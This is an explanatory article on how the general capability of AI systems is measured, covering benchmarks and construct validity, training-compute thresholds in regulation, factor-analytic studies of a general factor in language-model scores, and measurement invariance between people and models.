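# Measuring the general capability of AI systems: psychometric tests and measures of scale

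## What it means to measure general capability

General capability is whatever makes an AI system do well across many different tasks, as opposed to skill at one of them. A chess program can beat every human player and still be unable to add up a shopping bill. Today's chatbots run on systems that write code, translate, summarise contracts and solve examination problems, so a list of separate skills no longer describes them well. Researchers, developers and governments want an overall measure of how capable such a system is, and there are two main ways to get one. The first, borrowed from the testing of people, is to give the system many questions and infer its abilities from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The second is to measure the system's size or the amount of computation used to train it.

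*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) uses "skill" for performance at a given task and "ability" for what underlies skill at a broad range of tasks, including tasks that neither the system nor its developers have met before. Most of the difficulty in measuring general capability comes from having to account for these unfamiliar tasks.

### Language models and their size

A language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text to carry out tasks with language. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes GPT-5 from ChatGPT, the system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and filters. The difference matters for measurement because a test run through ChatGPT tests the whole system, whereas size is a property of a model.

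Parameters are the numbers inside a model that determine how it turns an input into an output. A straight line fitted to data has two parameters, its slope and its height. LLaMA-3.1-405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion. The total number of parameters in a model is its parameter count, written N. Most parameters in a neural network are weights, the strengths of the connections between its simple processing units.

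A model's parameters are numbers learned from training data rather than set by hand. For a leading model, that data consists of an immense number of examples from across the internet. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a model trained on enough romantic English poetry of the nineteenth century can recognise new poems in that style and produce more of them. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model predicts pieces of text, and the training program compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Post-training refines the result, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer can check.

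Training compute, written C, is the total number of operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that rate for a week, or 604,800 seconds, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Multiplying this by the number of chips gives the total for the run. C increases with the number of parameters and the amount of training data. It does not include the computation a finished model uses to answer questions.

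A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a task and a scoring rule that together stand for some phenomenon of interest. In the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve grade-school math word problems, and the scoring rule is an exact match with the correct answer. An item, or single question, might ask how much change a customer gets from twenty dollars after buying three notebooks at four dollars each. Only the answer "8" earns the point, so a response that reasons soundly but makes a mistake at the end earns nothing.

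### Constructs, proxies and the quality of a test

Suppose a school wants to know how good a pupil is at mathematics. Teachers cannot observe this ability directly, so they infer it from what the pupil does. Psychologists call a quantity of this sort a construct. If the pupil scores 70 on a test, that score is an observation the school can use to learn about the construct. A college without test scores might instead use the number of years the applicant spent at school. Years of schooling are a proxy for mathematical ability, which means that the college can look them up and use them in place of the ability because the two are correlated. Unlike a test score, they do not come from watching the applicant do mathematics. The distinction between observations and proxies is not sharp, and Bean and colleagues call benchmark scores proxies too.

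Reliability is how far a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it or swaps in equivalent items. If a pupil gets 70 on Monday and 45 on an equally hard test on Thursday, with nothing learned or forgotten in between, the test is unreliable. Construct validity is how far a test measures the construct its makers say it measures. A maths test full of long word problems partly measures reading, so a good mathematician who reads slowly will do badly on it every time. Those scores would be reliable but poor evidence of mathematical ability. Years of schooling are an extreme case, because anyone who recounts them gets the same number, but two applicants with the same number may differ greatly in what they can do.

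Validity is harder to test than reliability, and psychologists test it indirectly. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual checks. Scores should correlate with measures of related constructs (convergent validity), so scores on a mathematics test should correlate fairly well with marks in physics. They should correlate less with measures of unrelated constructs, such as spelling (discriminant validity). They should also predict some outcome outside the test, such as how well a pupil later does in an engineering course (predictive validity).

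AI researchers have often skipped these steps. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they mostly report benchmark results as if the result and the capability were the same thing. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) separates four levels: the background concept (everything people might mean by "good at mathematics"), the systematized concept (an explicit definition, such as solving algebra problems of a stated level without a calculator), the instrument (the exam and its marking scheme) and the measurements (the marks). Machine-learning researchers tend to go from the background concept to the instrument with little or no definition in between.

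In the review by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts examined 445 articles that introduced benchmarks, all from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Some 53% offered evidence of construct validity, but even an author's suggestion that the design better captured what users want could count as evidence. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review also shows that the choice of test items can introduce a validity flaw that is easy to miss. When an exam forbids calculators, its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on such questions would not predict how it does with larger numbers.

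### Three uses of a measure

Whether a measure is good enough depends on its use. A company choosing between two models needs a ranking. A hospital considering whether to let a model draft its discharge letters needs a prediction of how the model will perform on those letters. A legislator who wants to place duties on the most powerful models needs a criterion for which models the duties cover, and officials and developers must interpret it the same way. Driving laws use age in this way, as a proxy for skill.

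A measure can serve one of these uses and fail another, as the average score on a benchmark does. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which averages 79.8% on AIME, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition. That average helps a buyer compare DeepSeek-R1 with competing models, but it can't be used to predict which problems the model will get right, because it gives an easy problem and a hard one the same 79.8% chance of being solved.

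The standard measure of this kind of prediction is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item that the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen item that it got wrong, with ties counting as half. A perfect predictor scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Using the average score to predict single items also gives exactly 0.5.

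Heim and Koessler recommend using training compute as an initial filter for deciding which models a rule covers, as in the European Union's AI Act, which sets a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP (about 53,000 A100 chips running at their rated speed for a week). They advise against using it to decide which safeguards a model must ultimately have, because they consider it a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. For that decision, they would use tests of what the model can do, which track risk more closely but are harder to carry out and can only be run once the model exists.

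A measure can be judged valid only for a particular use. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) applies the same principle to law: the evidence has to support the particular use claimed for a system, and no universal accuracy threshold can establish validity. How much evidence is enough depends on factors such as how severe the errors would be, whether they could be reversed, and what alternatives are feasible.

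### Four targets of prediction

Prediction is itself several undertakings, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the next. In rough order of difficulty, the targets are these:

1. A new item of a known kind. The forecaster has seen a model's answers to many items and must say whether it will get another one from the same pool right, such as one more word problem from GSM8K.
2. A new benchmark. The forecaster knows the model, but the items come from a test that played no part in fitting the predictor and may differ in subject, format and difficulty. Such a prediction is out of distribution, meaning that it concerns tasks unlike those behind the predictor.
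3. A model not yet built. There are no answers from this model to learn from. The forecaster has the record of earlier models and the plans for the new one: how many parameters, how much data, how much compute.
4. A kind of task nobody has tested. No model has produced a score on anything of the sort, and there may not even be an item to look at.

The step from the first target to the second has been the easiest to study, because researchers can imitate it by withholding data. Zhou and colleagues built a predictor that uses ratings of each item's demands and tested it on 15 language models and 20 benchmarks. Its AUROC was 0.84 on new items of kinds it had already seen, 0.81 when they withheld whole tasks, and 0.75 when they withheld whole benchmarks. These figures are averages over the models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions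 also scored 0.84 on new items, but fell to 0.69 on new benchmarks. A third predictor, which used a simple numerical summary of the words in each question, fell from 0.81 to 0.48, slightly worse than chance. The three were within 0.03 of each other on new items, so a comparison on the first target alone would not have revealed how much they differed on new benchmarks.

Developers have a practical interest in target 3 because they want to know what a training run will produce before they pay for it. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about 70 million dollars, on what they call a rather optimistic assumption about prices. Whether target 3 is harder than predicting results on a new benchmark depends on how detailed the forecast has to be. The next model's average score on a familiar benchmark may well be easier to predict than a familiar model's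 answers to individual items on an unfamiliar one.

Target 4 is awkward to check, because testing a forecast about an untested kind of task requires building a test, and then that kind of task is no longer untested. Researchers can simulate the situation by withholding benchmarks, but those benchmarks cover only what somebody had already thought to test.

The four targets grade what an observer can foresee, whereas Chollet's similar-looking scale grades AI systems by what they can handle. Local generalization covers new cases of a known task, such as telling cats from dogs in photographs that the system has not seen. Broad generalization covers a whole domain of activity, like driving or housework, including situations that the designers did not foresee. Extreme generalization extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. What a system can handle and what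 an observer can foresee can differ, because a system may cope with a new task that nobody expected it to manage, and an observer may correctly predict that a system will fail.

### Two approaches

Those who favour the psychometric approach start from the fact that users will set a general-purpose system tasks that no tester thought of. Wang and colleagues propose applying the methods of psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, to AI. BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, includes some on biology and medicine, but they argue that no such list could cover everything people might ask of a general medical assistant. Their alternative borrows an assumption from the behavioural sciences, that a fairly small number of constructs underlies a wide range of behaviour. A driving test is enough if the only question is whether a system can drive a car. But to predict how well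 it will find its way in a new place, recognise a rotated shape and draw up plans for an engine, testers would measure spatial reasoning, a construct on which all three depend. Testers first identify the constructs, from expert judgement or from patterns in test results. These may include a general factor, one statistical dimension behind most of the shared variation in scores, and they need not be human constructs. Testers then write items that call on each construct and as little else as possible, and finally check the test's reliability and validity. Wang and colleagues expect that measuring the right constructs will let them predict performance on tasks nobody has tried, even in medical practices yet to be developed, which is a claim about target 4.

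Those who favour measures of scale point out that developers have obtained more capable models largely by training bigger ones on more data with more compute. The fitted formulas called scaling laws relate a model's error to these quantities, and lower error tends to go with better performance on tasks. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is a practical measure because it is a single number, is easy to calculate, and does not go out of date as benchmarks do. A developer can estimate it before training begins, from the design of the model and the amount of data, so it is available for target 3, when no test can be run. It is also hard to game. A company might hold down its model's score on a particular benchmark to escape a rule without making the model much less capable, but with a given design and training method it cannot cut compute without losing capability. Parameter count shares some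 of these advantages, since it is also a single number that the developer fixes in advance. Compute has the further advantage for regulators that the firms renting out the chips can confirm how much a developer used without seeing the model or its training data.

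## The general factor in test scores

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to have a good memory and to be quick at puzzles with shapes. Psychologists call this pattern a positive manifold, meaning that all the correlations between the tests are positive. The English psychologist Charles Spearman described it in 1904 and proposed that a single quantity, which he called g for general intelligence, accounted for it. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) gives the average correlation between mental tests in people as about 0.45 to 0.50 and reports an average correlation of 0.73 among the language models it studied.

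Whether correlations between test scores show that language models have a general ability, and perhaps a more general one than people have, depends partly on how psychologists derive a general factor from such correlations.

### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis starts from a table of scores, with one row for each test-taker and one column for each test. In this case the test-takers are language models, an analogy that *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes as mathematical rather than cognitive. The basic equation for one test-taker is

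x = Lf + e

where x is the list of its test scores, f is the list of its levels on one or more unobserved factors, and L is a table of factor loadings, which give the strength with which each score depends on each factor. The last term, e, is error, which covers whatever is peculiar to one test or one sitting.

Suppose three tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on a single factor, and all scores are scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A language model one standard deviation above average on the factor should score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on the tests. If it scores 1.1, 0.6 and 0.7, its errors are +0.2, −0.2 and 0. The errors are unrelated to one another and to the factor, so any two tests correlate only because both depend on the factor, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. The correlation is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for the first two tests, 0.63 for the first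 and third, and 0.56 for the second and third. The share of a test's variance that comes from the factor is the square of its loading, which is 81%, 64% and 49% for the three tests. The average of these shares is 65%, which researchers report as the share of the variance that the factor accounts for.

Researchers can see only the correlations, so they have to work back to the loadings. With three tests, multiplying 0.72 by 0.63 and dividing by 0.56 gives 0.81, the square of the first loading. But three correlations are just enough to determine three loadings, so the model fits perfectly and the fit doesn't test it. Adding a fourth test makes the model testable. If the fourth test's loading is 0.6, it should correlate at 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42 with the other three. If its correlation with the third test is 0.70 instead, one factor is not enough, and the analyst must either add a second factor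 or allow the errors of those two tests to correlate.

Many AI researchers use a related method, principal component analysis, which has no error term. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variance as possible, including some that belongs to single tests, so it gives higher percentages. For the three tests above, the first principal component accounts for 76% of the variance, compared with 65% for the general factor calculated from the same correlations. A mean correlation of 0.73 across 12 tests implies a first component that accounts for about 75% or more, whereas Ilić and Gignac's general factor accounts for 65.6%. Percentages from the two methods are not comparable without an adjustment.

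These percentages describe differences between test-takers. If every model in a sample scored between 20% and 25% on every test, but always in the same order, the general factor would be very strong even though all the models did poorly. Ilić and Gignac point out that computer scientists mostly use "artificial general intelligence" to mean a level of ability, usually the human level, while in psychology general intelligence is a pattern of correlations found among people of both low and high ability.

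A factor analysis can be exploratory or confirmatory. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* explains that in an exploratory analysis, the researcher lets the data determine all the loadings and then works out what the factors might be. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher states in advance which tests depend on which factors, sets the other loadings to zero, and checks whether the resulting model can still reproduce the correlations. Confirmatory analysis is the stricter test if the researcher chose the structure in advance.

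Researchers judge the fit with standard indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) is 1 for a perfect fit, and 0.90 is a common minimum. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is 0 for a perfect fit, and 0.10 is a common maximum. Some researchers set stricter limits for both.

### Three factors or one

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, reported what they believed was the first study of this kind on language models. They analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 of the 34 tasks in HELM, a large public collection of benchmarks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. A procedure that weighs fit against the number of factors selected three factors, which accounted for 82% of the variance in an exploratory analysis. Based on the tasks that loaded on each factor, they interpreted the three as comprehension (33% of the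 variance), language modelling, or predicting the next piece of a text (31%), and reasoning (17%). They concluded that the capabilities of language models are "not monolithic".

The fit was weak, with a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26. Burnell and colleagues expected this from such a small sample and repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better on small samples, which also produced three factors with much the same tasks on each. But no method can make up for a lack of variety among the models. In their published factor scores, two versions of one OpenAI model, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, score 3.11 and 3.58 on reasoning. The next best model scores 1.04, and most of the rest are slightly below zero. Those two versions account for about 78% of the variation in the reasoning scores. The factor may well reflect reasoning, but it could also reflect anything else that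 set OpenAI's best model of 2022 apart from its competitors.

Finding three factors does not rule out a general factor. When an analysis has more than one factor, many sets of loadings reproduce the correlations equally well, and the analyst chooses among them by convention. Burnell and colleagues chose a method that lets the factors correlate. Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43, and a second analysis could treat that overlap as a general factor above the three. But reasoning and language modelling correlated at only 0.22, with a confidence interval that included zero.

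Ilić and Gignac tested a theory on a much larger sample. In March 2024 they downloaded the results of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models and benchmark scores, and kept 591 after removing models too similar to others. They assembled 12 tests to represent four abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard account of human cognitive abilities: fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. All the correlations between tests were positive, from 0.35 to 0.99.

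Their planned model, which had a general factor above these four abilities, failed because it produced a negative variance for two of them, which is impossible. They then explored the data. A single factor fitted poorly. Two factors did not fit well enough either, but the factors correlated at 0.78, which suggested a large general factor. Finally, they tried a structure in which all 12 tests load on a general factor and the reading and knowledge tests also share a smaller one. They allowed the errors to correlate for three pairs of tests, two because of very high correlations and the third because the software's diagnostics suggested it.

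This final model fitted the data acceptably, with a CFI of 0.984. Its RMSEA of 0.089 was above the researchers' limit of 0.08, but they accepted it because another fit index was very good. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with the usual 40 to 50% in people, and the average loading on it was 0.81. A composite of algebra, statistics and econometrics questions had the highest loading, 0.96. Larger models tended to score higher on the factor.

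Ilić and Gignac built the accepted model after looking at the data, so its good fit is weaker evidence than the same fit would have been for the planned model. Repeatedly adjusting a structure to one set of correlations will usually produce one that fits them. The results were similar in two larger samples, but all three samples came from the same pool of 2,415 AI models. The smaller factor for reading and knowledge is less certain than the strong general factor, which tests with an average correlation of 0.73 will produce under almost any structure.

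Later work on other collections of scores has also found one dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis of 156 models on 10 benchmarks, in which a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance and every loading was above 0.76. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes one large principal component and a second that was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on the second were good at tasks that require a series of actions but bad at vision and mathematics, a profile the article calls "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) finds that two dimensions capture the main variation across 84 models and 133 benchmarks. It notes that this pattern describes current models and may not hold for future ones.

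Studies disagree over whether there are one, two or three factors. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that they disagree because the population of AI systems keeps changing and because each study used a moderate set of benchmarks that did not cover the full range of cognitive tasks.

### The factor from 2019 to 2025

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half the scores were missing, because people rarely run old benchmarks on new models or new benchmarks on old ones. He had complete scores for 19 models on five benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science). The first principal component accounted for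 90% of the variance in these scores.

Much of the correlation between benchmarks comes from progress over time. A model from 2025 beats a model from 2023 at nearly everything, so a sample that spans several years will show high correlations whatever the structure of ability at any one time. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* gives the same warning about its own figures. Krakauer removed the trend by predicting each benchmark score from the model's release date and analysing only how much better or worse each model did than others of its time. Release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. In the remaining variance, all the correlations were still positive and the first component accounted for 77%, so the general factor does not only reflect progress over time.

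Krakauer also divided the models by release date and analysed each period separately, on four benchmarks without GPQA Diamond:

| Period | Models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

He interprets the fall after March 2024 as a real divergence between models. In his account, all the laboratories at first built bigger networks and trained them on more data, then began to specialise in models that write code, use tools, or reason at length before they answer. In the last period, a second component appeared that separated mathematical reasoning from recall of knowledge.

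The samples are too small to support much of this. Three models provide almost no information about the first period, so there is little evidence for the "rise" in the title. Krakauer writes that the second component in the last period is unconfirmed, because the usual significance test can't be applied with four models and four benchmarks. The fall from 92% to 80% is based on 15 models. It also has a simpler explanation, because correlations shrink when the test-takers become more alike. Suppose two tests each measure the general factor plus some error, and they correlate at 0.8 in a sample with a wide spread of ability. If the spread is halved and the tests and their errors stay the same, the correlation drops to 0.5. Something similar may have happened in 2024, as many developers caught up with the leaders and scores moved closer to the maximum. In Krakauer's data, the average score on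 the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the second and third periods.

His finding of trade-offs between capabilities needs more caution than he gives it, because his method itself produces negative correlations. After subtracting the first component from the scores on the five benchmarks, he found that 7 of the 10 correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that beneath the general factor, a gain in one capability comes at the expense of another. But all five benchmarks have almost equal weights on the first component, which makes it close to a plain average. When a model's average is subtracted from its five scores, the remainders must add up to zero, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark must be below it on another. Five quantities that always sum to zero and have equal variance have an average correlation of exactly −0.25.

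The remaining positive correlations are more informative. MATH still correlated with GPQA Diamond (0.59), and GSM8K with HumanEval (0.53), which suggests some difference between hard reasoning and routine execution. That difference is small compared with the first component.

### From correlated scores to a general ability

The positive manifold among language models is well established, but a general ability is only one of several possible causes.

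Some of the correlation comes from the choice of tests. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests come from one benchmark, MMLU, and have the same multiple-choice format, so a model that handles the format badly will lose points on all nine. The tests of European and American history correlate at 0.97. None of the 12 measures spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed, which test batteries for people usually include. Ilić and Gignac accept that this narrowness probably raised the factor's share of the variance, but they doubt that it explains all of the difference between models and people. They note that even among the verbal tests of the Wechsler scales, a widely used set of intelligence tests, the average correlation in people is only 0.55 to 0.60.

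The length of the tests also partly explains the high correlations. Random error lowers correlations, and longer tests reduce that error. Models can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, which is still above the human figure.

Results are similar for more varied benchmarks. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The high correlation across categories is good evidence for a general factor. The small gap between the two figures is a problem for measuring separate abilities, because a mathematics benchmark that correlates almost as well with a test of general knowledge as with another mathematics benchmark has little discriminant validity. *A Neuropsychologically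 Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* finds a single factor and interprets it both as strong evidence for a general capability and as a sign that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing.

Factor analysis relies on differences between models' scores, so a task that every model fails contributes nothing to it, however broad the set of benchmarks. An ability that all current models lack would not show up in any of these studies, even if it might be important for future models.

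Doubts about the sample of models are harder to settle. In a study of people, each person is a separate case, but many of the models on Hugging Face are modified copies of a few originals, such as Meta's LLaMA and the models of the French company Mistral. Copies enlarge the sample without adding much information. In the extreme case, a sample might consist of 300 variants of a weak model and 300 variants of a strong one. Any two tests on which the strong model does better would then correlate almost perfectly, though the sample effectively contains only two cases.

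Ilić and Gignac removed 85% of the models they had downloaded to reduce this problem. In the strictest of their three samples, they treated two models as duplicates if they had similar names and the same parameter count, which will miss copies with new names. Their figures suggest that some grouping remained. On the test of American history, the average score was 65% but the median was 79%, and the spread of scores was typical of two clusters, one low and one high. Burnell and colleagues had the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since 25 of their 29 models came from six product lines.

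A deeper doubt is whether language models form a population at all. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* points out that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and that the set of available models changes much faster than any human population. A factor found in one year's models may therefore not appear in the next year's.

The items may also be less independent than they look. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel et al., 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard and found evidence of local dependence, meaning that answers to some items are correlated for reasons other than the ability the test is meant to measure. Several questions about one passage would have this effect. Local dependence makes a test look more reliable than it is. But the paper also found that current reporting practice underestimates how strongly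 benchmarks are related, so correcting the errors in these scores will not necessarily weaken the general factor.

Krakauer suggests that overlapping training data from the internet may create correlations that have nothing to do with a shared mechanism. But a factor describes differences between models, and data that every model had in common could not by itself produce any. The differences could instead come from how much good text each developer collected. A larger and cleaner collection contains more history, law, medicine and mathematics, so a model trained on it improves at all of them together. Developers also know the popular benchmarks and work to raise their scores on them, and a company with more resources can do this for every benchmark at once. In either case, the general factor would be closer to a measure of how thoroughly a model had been trained than of how well it solves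 problems.

Even if a broad and varied sample produced a strong factor, it would still be unclear what the factor is. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical regularity, from psychological g, a real capacity that causes people to do well or badly on all the tests. Psychologists have argued about psychological g for over a century. In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a positive manifold can arise without it. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on 73 of them picked at random. Two tests will then have about 53 skills in common, and their scores will correlate at about 0.73, the average correlation that Ilić and Gignac found. Factor analysis would find a strong general factor, even though the example includes no general ability and the scores correlate only because the tests share skills.

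Two more recent theories reach the same result in different ways. According to mutualism, separate abilities help one another grow, as when reading helps a child learn history, which gives the child more to read. According to process overlap theory, most tests require some of the same mental processes in different combinations. On all three accounts, g summarises the correlations but does not cause them, just as a share index summarises share prices without moving them.

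Correlations alone can't be used to choose between these accounts, because all of them can produce the same table. It is more informative to change a model and see which scores move. Burnell and colleagues' data allow something close to this experiment, because their sample includes three small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 (ada, babbage and curie) along with InstructGPT versions trained further to follow instructions. All three InstructGPT versions scored lower on the language modelling factor, with ada dropping from −0.51 to −4.00, while their reasoning scores hardly changed. At least one broad ability can therefore change on its own, which would be surprising if all scores depended on a single capacity. However, three small models from one company are weak evidence, and predicting text is an unusual skill to lose, because instruction training is meant to move a model away from it.

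A company that wants to know roughly how a model will do on one more benchmark of a familiar type can use the factor as a summary about equally well under Thomson's theory or Spearman's. The difference between the theories matters for kinds of task that nobody has tested. If a single capacity causes success on all kinds of task, a model with a lot of it should do well on the new task too. If the factor only summarises many small skills, that prediction holds only as far as the new task uses the same skills.

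Ilić and Gignac also ask whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement. In psychology, an achievement test measures what someone has learned, while an intelligence test should include problems that are new to the person taking it. Most of the 12 tests examine school and university subjects that the training data covers at length. Two of the three tests meant to measure reasoning about unfamiliar problems were mathematics tests, and Ilić and Gignac call the set "at best, acceptable". The third was HellaSwag, which involves choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. Burnell and colleagues had labelled it as domain knowledge, and in their analysis it grouped with comprehension.

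For these reasons Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and avoid the word "intelligence". They leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, although Krakauer writes that they decided in favour of achievement. Ilić and Gignac mention a challenge that the psychologist Douglas Detterman set in 2011, after IBM's Watson had beaten two Jeopardy! champions. He proposed giving a computer a new set of intelligence tests written by experts, without letting its makers add data or algorithms to suit the questions. Because developers know they should not train their models on the benchmarks, Ilić and Gignac think current models may have met this condition to some extent. They add that the same models often fail to apply what they have learned to new cases and make mistakes that people of modest ability would avoid.

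## Whether a test score means the same for a machine as for a person

A law student who passes an exam has probably never seen the questions before, would give much the same answers if the questions were reworded, and knows more law than the exam covers. Examiners rarely need to check these things for a student, but they do for a language model, because it may have read the questions during training, may answer differently when the wording changes, and may lack the wider knowledge that a pass implies in a person.

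### Convergent, discriminant and predictive validity

Psychologists' three checks on construct validity also apply to AI, and Wang and colleagues give an example of each. A system's critical thinking scores should correlate with its argumentation scores (convergent validity) and less with its spatial reasoning scores (discriminant validity). Chatbots that do well on a test of emotional understanding should get better reviews from users (predictive validity).

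Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted the first two checks to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They labelled each benchmark with the concept its makers set out to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. Then they ranked the models on each benchmark and correlated the rankings for every pair of benchmarks. The rankings from two reasoning benchmarks should be more similar than those from a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. Among the 17 capability benchmarks, the rankings were often as similar across concepts as within them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* points out that a model's ability to solve mathematical problems does not by itself justify treating mathematical reasoning as a separate capability. The result counts less against the idea of general capability than against separate capabilities,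 since a strong general factor would produce this pattern.

The 39 safety benchmarks had the opposite problem, in that rankings on benchmarks with the same label often correlated weakly, perhaps because their makers defined words such as "bias" differently. BBQ, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions intended to reveal social bias. When Desai and colleagues ranked models by accuracy on BBQ, the ranking resembled those from reasoning benchmarks more than those from other bias benchmarks. A developer could therefore report progress on bias when its model had only become better at reasoning, and BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. Sometimes benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, correlated more strongly than benchmarks of the same concept.

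Predictive evidence is harder to interpret, because someone has to choose which outcome the scores should predict. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared models' scores on the first two versions of ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles, with their standing on LMArena, a website where users vote for the answer they prefer. Users did not consistently prefer the models with higher puzzle scores. This counts against the puzzles only if votes are a good criterion for general capability. Users may vote for a pleasant tone, and few may set tasks that require abstract reasoning.

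### Measurement invariance

A test with good evidence of validity among people may still fail among machines. Comparing the two groups requires measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same ability have the same chances of each score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the formal definition:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

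Here X is the score, ξ is the ability, g is the group, and F is the distribution of scores. In a simple linear model, the score on one item is

X = α + λξ + ε

where λ is the factor loading, α is the expected score when ξ is zero, and ε is error. If α differs between people and models, equal scores do not imply equal ability. If λ differs, the same difference in ability produces a different change in score.

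Processing speed, for example, may not load on intelligence in machines as it does in people. Psychologists use it as an indicator of intelligence because people who think quickly tend to do well on other tests. Wang and colleagues point out that small language models usually run faster than large ones without being more intelligent, so the loading among models could be zero or negative.

Psychologists examine invariance closely even when they move a test from one group of people to another, as *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) notes. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) show what can happen when researchers skip this step, using answers from 20,993 people and 56 language models to a 300-statement personality questionnaire. Roughly half the statements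 about each trait are worded in the opposite direction. An anxious person agrees with "I worry about things" and disagrees with "I keep my cool", whereas someone who agrees with everything agrees with both. Average answers to the two kinds of statement will correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively if they differ mainly in this response bias.

For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models. When the two averages vary equally, bias accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variation, where r is the correlation. Bias therefore accounts for 9% of the variation among people and 84% among models. Across all five traits, the shares were 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

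The final scores can hide such a bias. Five of the 56 models gave the same answer to every statement. If a model always answers 5 on a five-point scale and half the statements are scored in reverse, half its 5s count as 1s and its average is 3. Human averages also lie near the middle of the scale, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one sample that Sühr and colleagues cite, so the model appears to have an ordinary human personality.

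Bias can dominate the result of a personality test because the statements have no right answers. On an ability test with the right answers spread evenly over the options, a model that always chose the first option would score badly. The figures for personality therefore do not carry over to ability tests, but testers still need to check those tests for bias. They also cannot assume that larger models are free of it. Among the 46 open models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, the bias was only slightly smaller in larger models, and Meyer and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between size and bias for any trait.

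Wang and colleagues write that language models also differ from people in that reversing the order of the questions in a personality questionnaire can change their answers substantially. They suggest checking tests that both people and AI systems take for differential item functioning, which means looking for items that one group gets right much more often than the other when people and models have the same estimated ability. This check requires some items that work equally well in both groups, because the ability estimates come from the same test.

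Professional examinations rely on assumptions about the people who take them. A person who knows enough law to pass the bar examination is unlikely to invent court cases, so the examination doesn't need to test for that. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for citing fake cases generated by an AI system. They present this as a risk of inferring human capabilities from AI test results, but offer no evidence that the lawyers had relied on a model's examination score.

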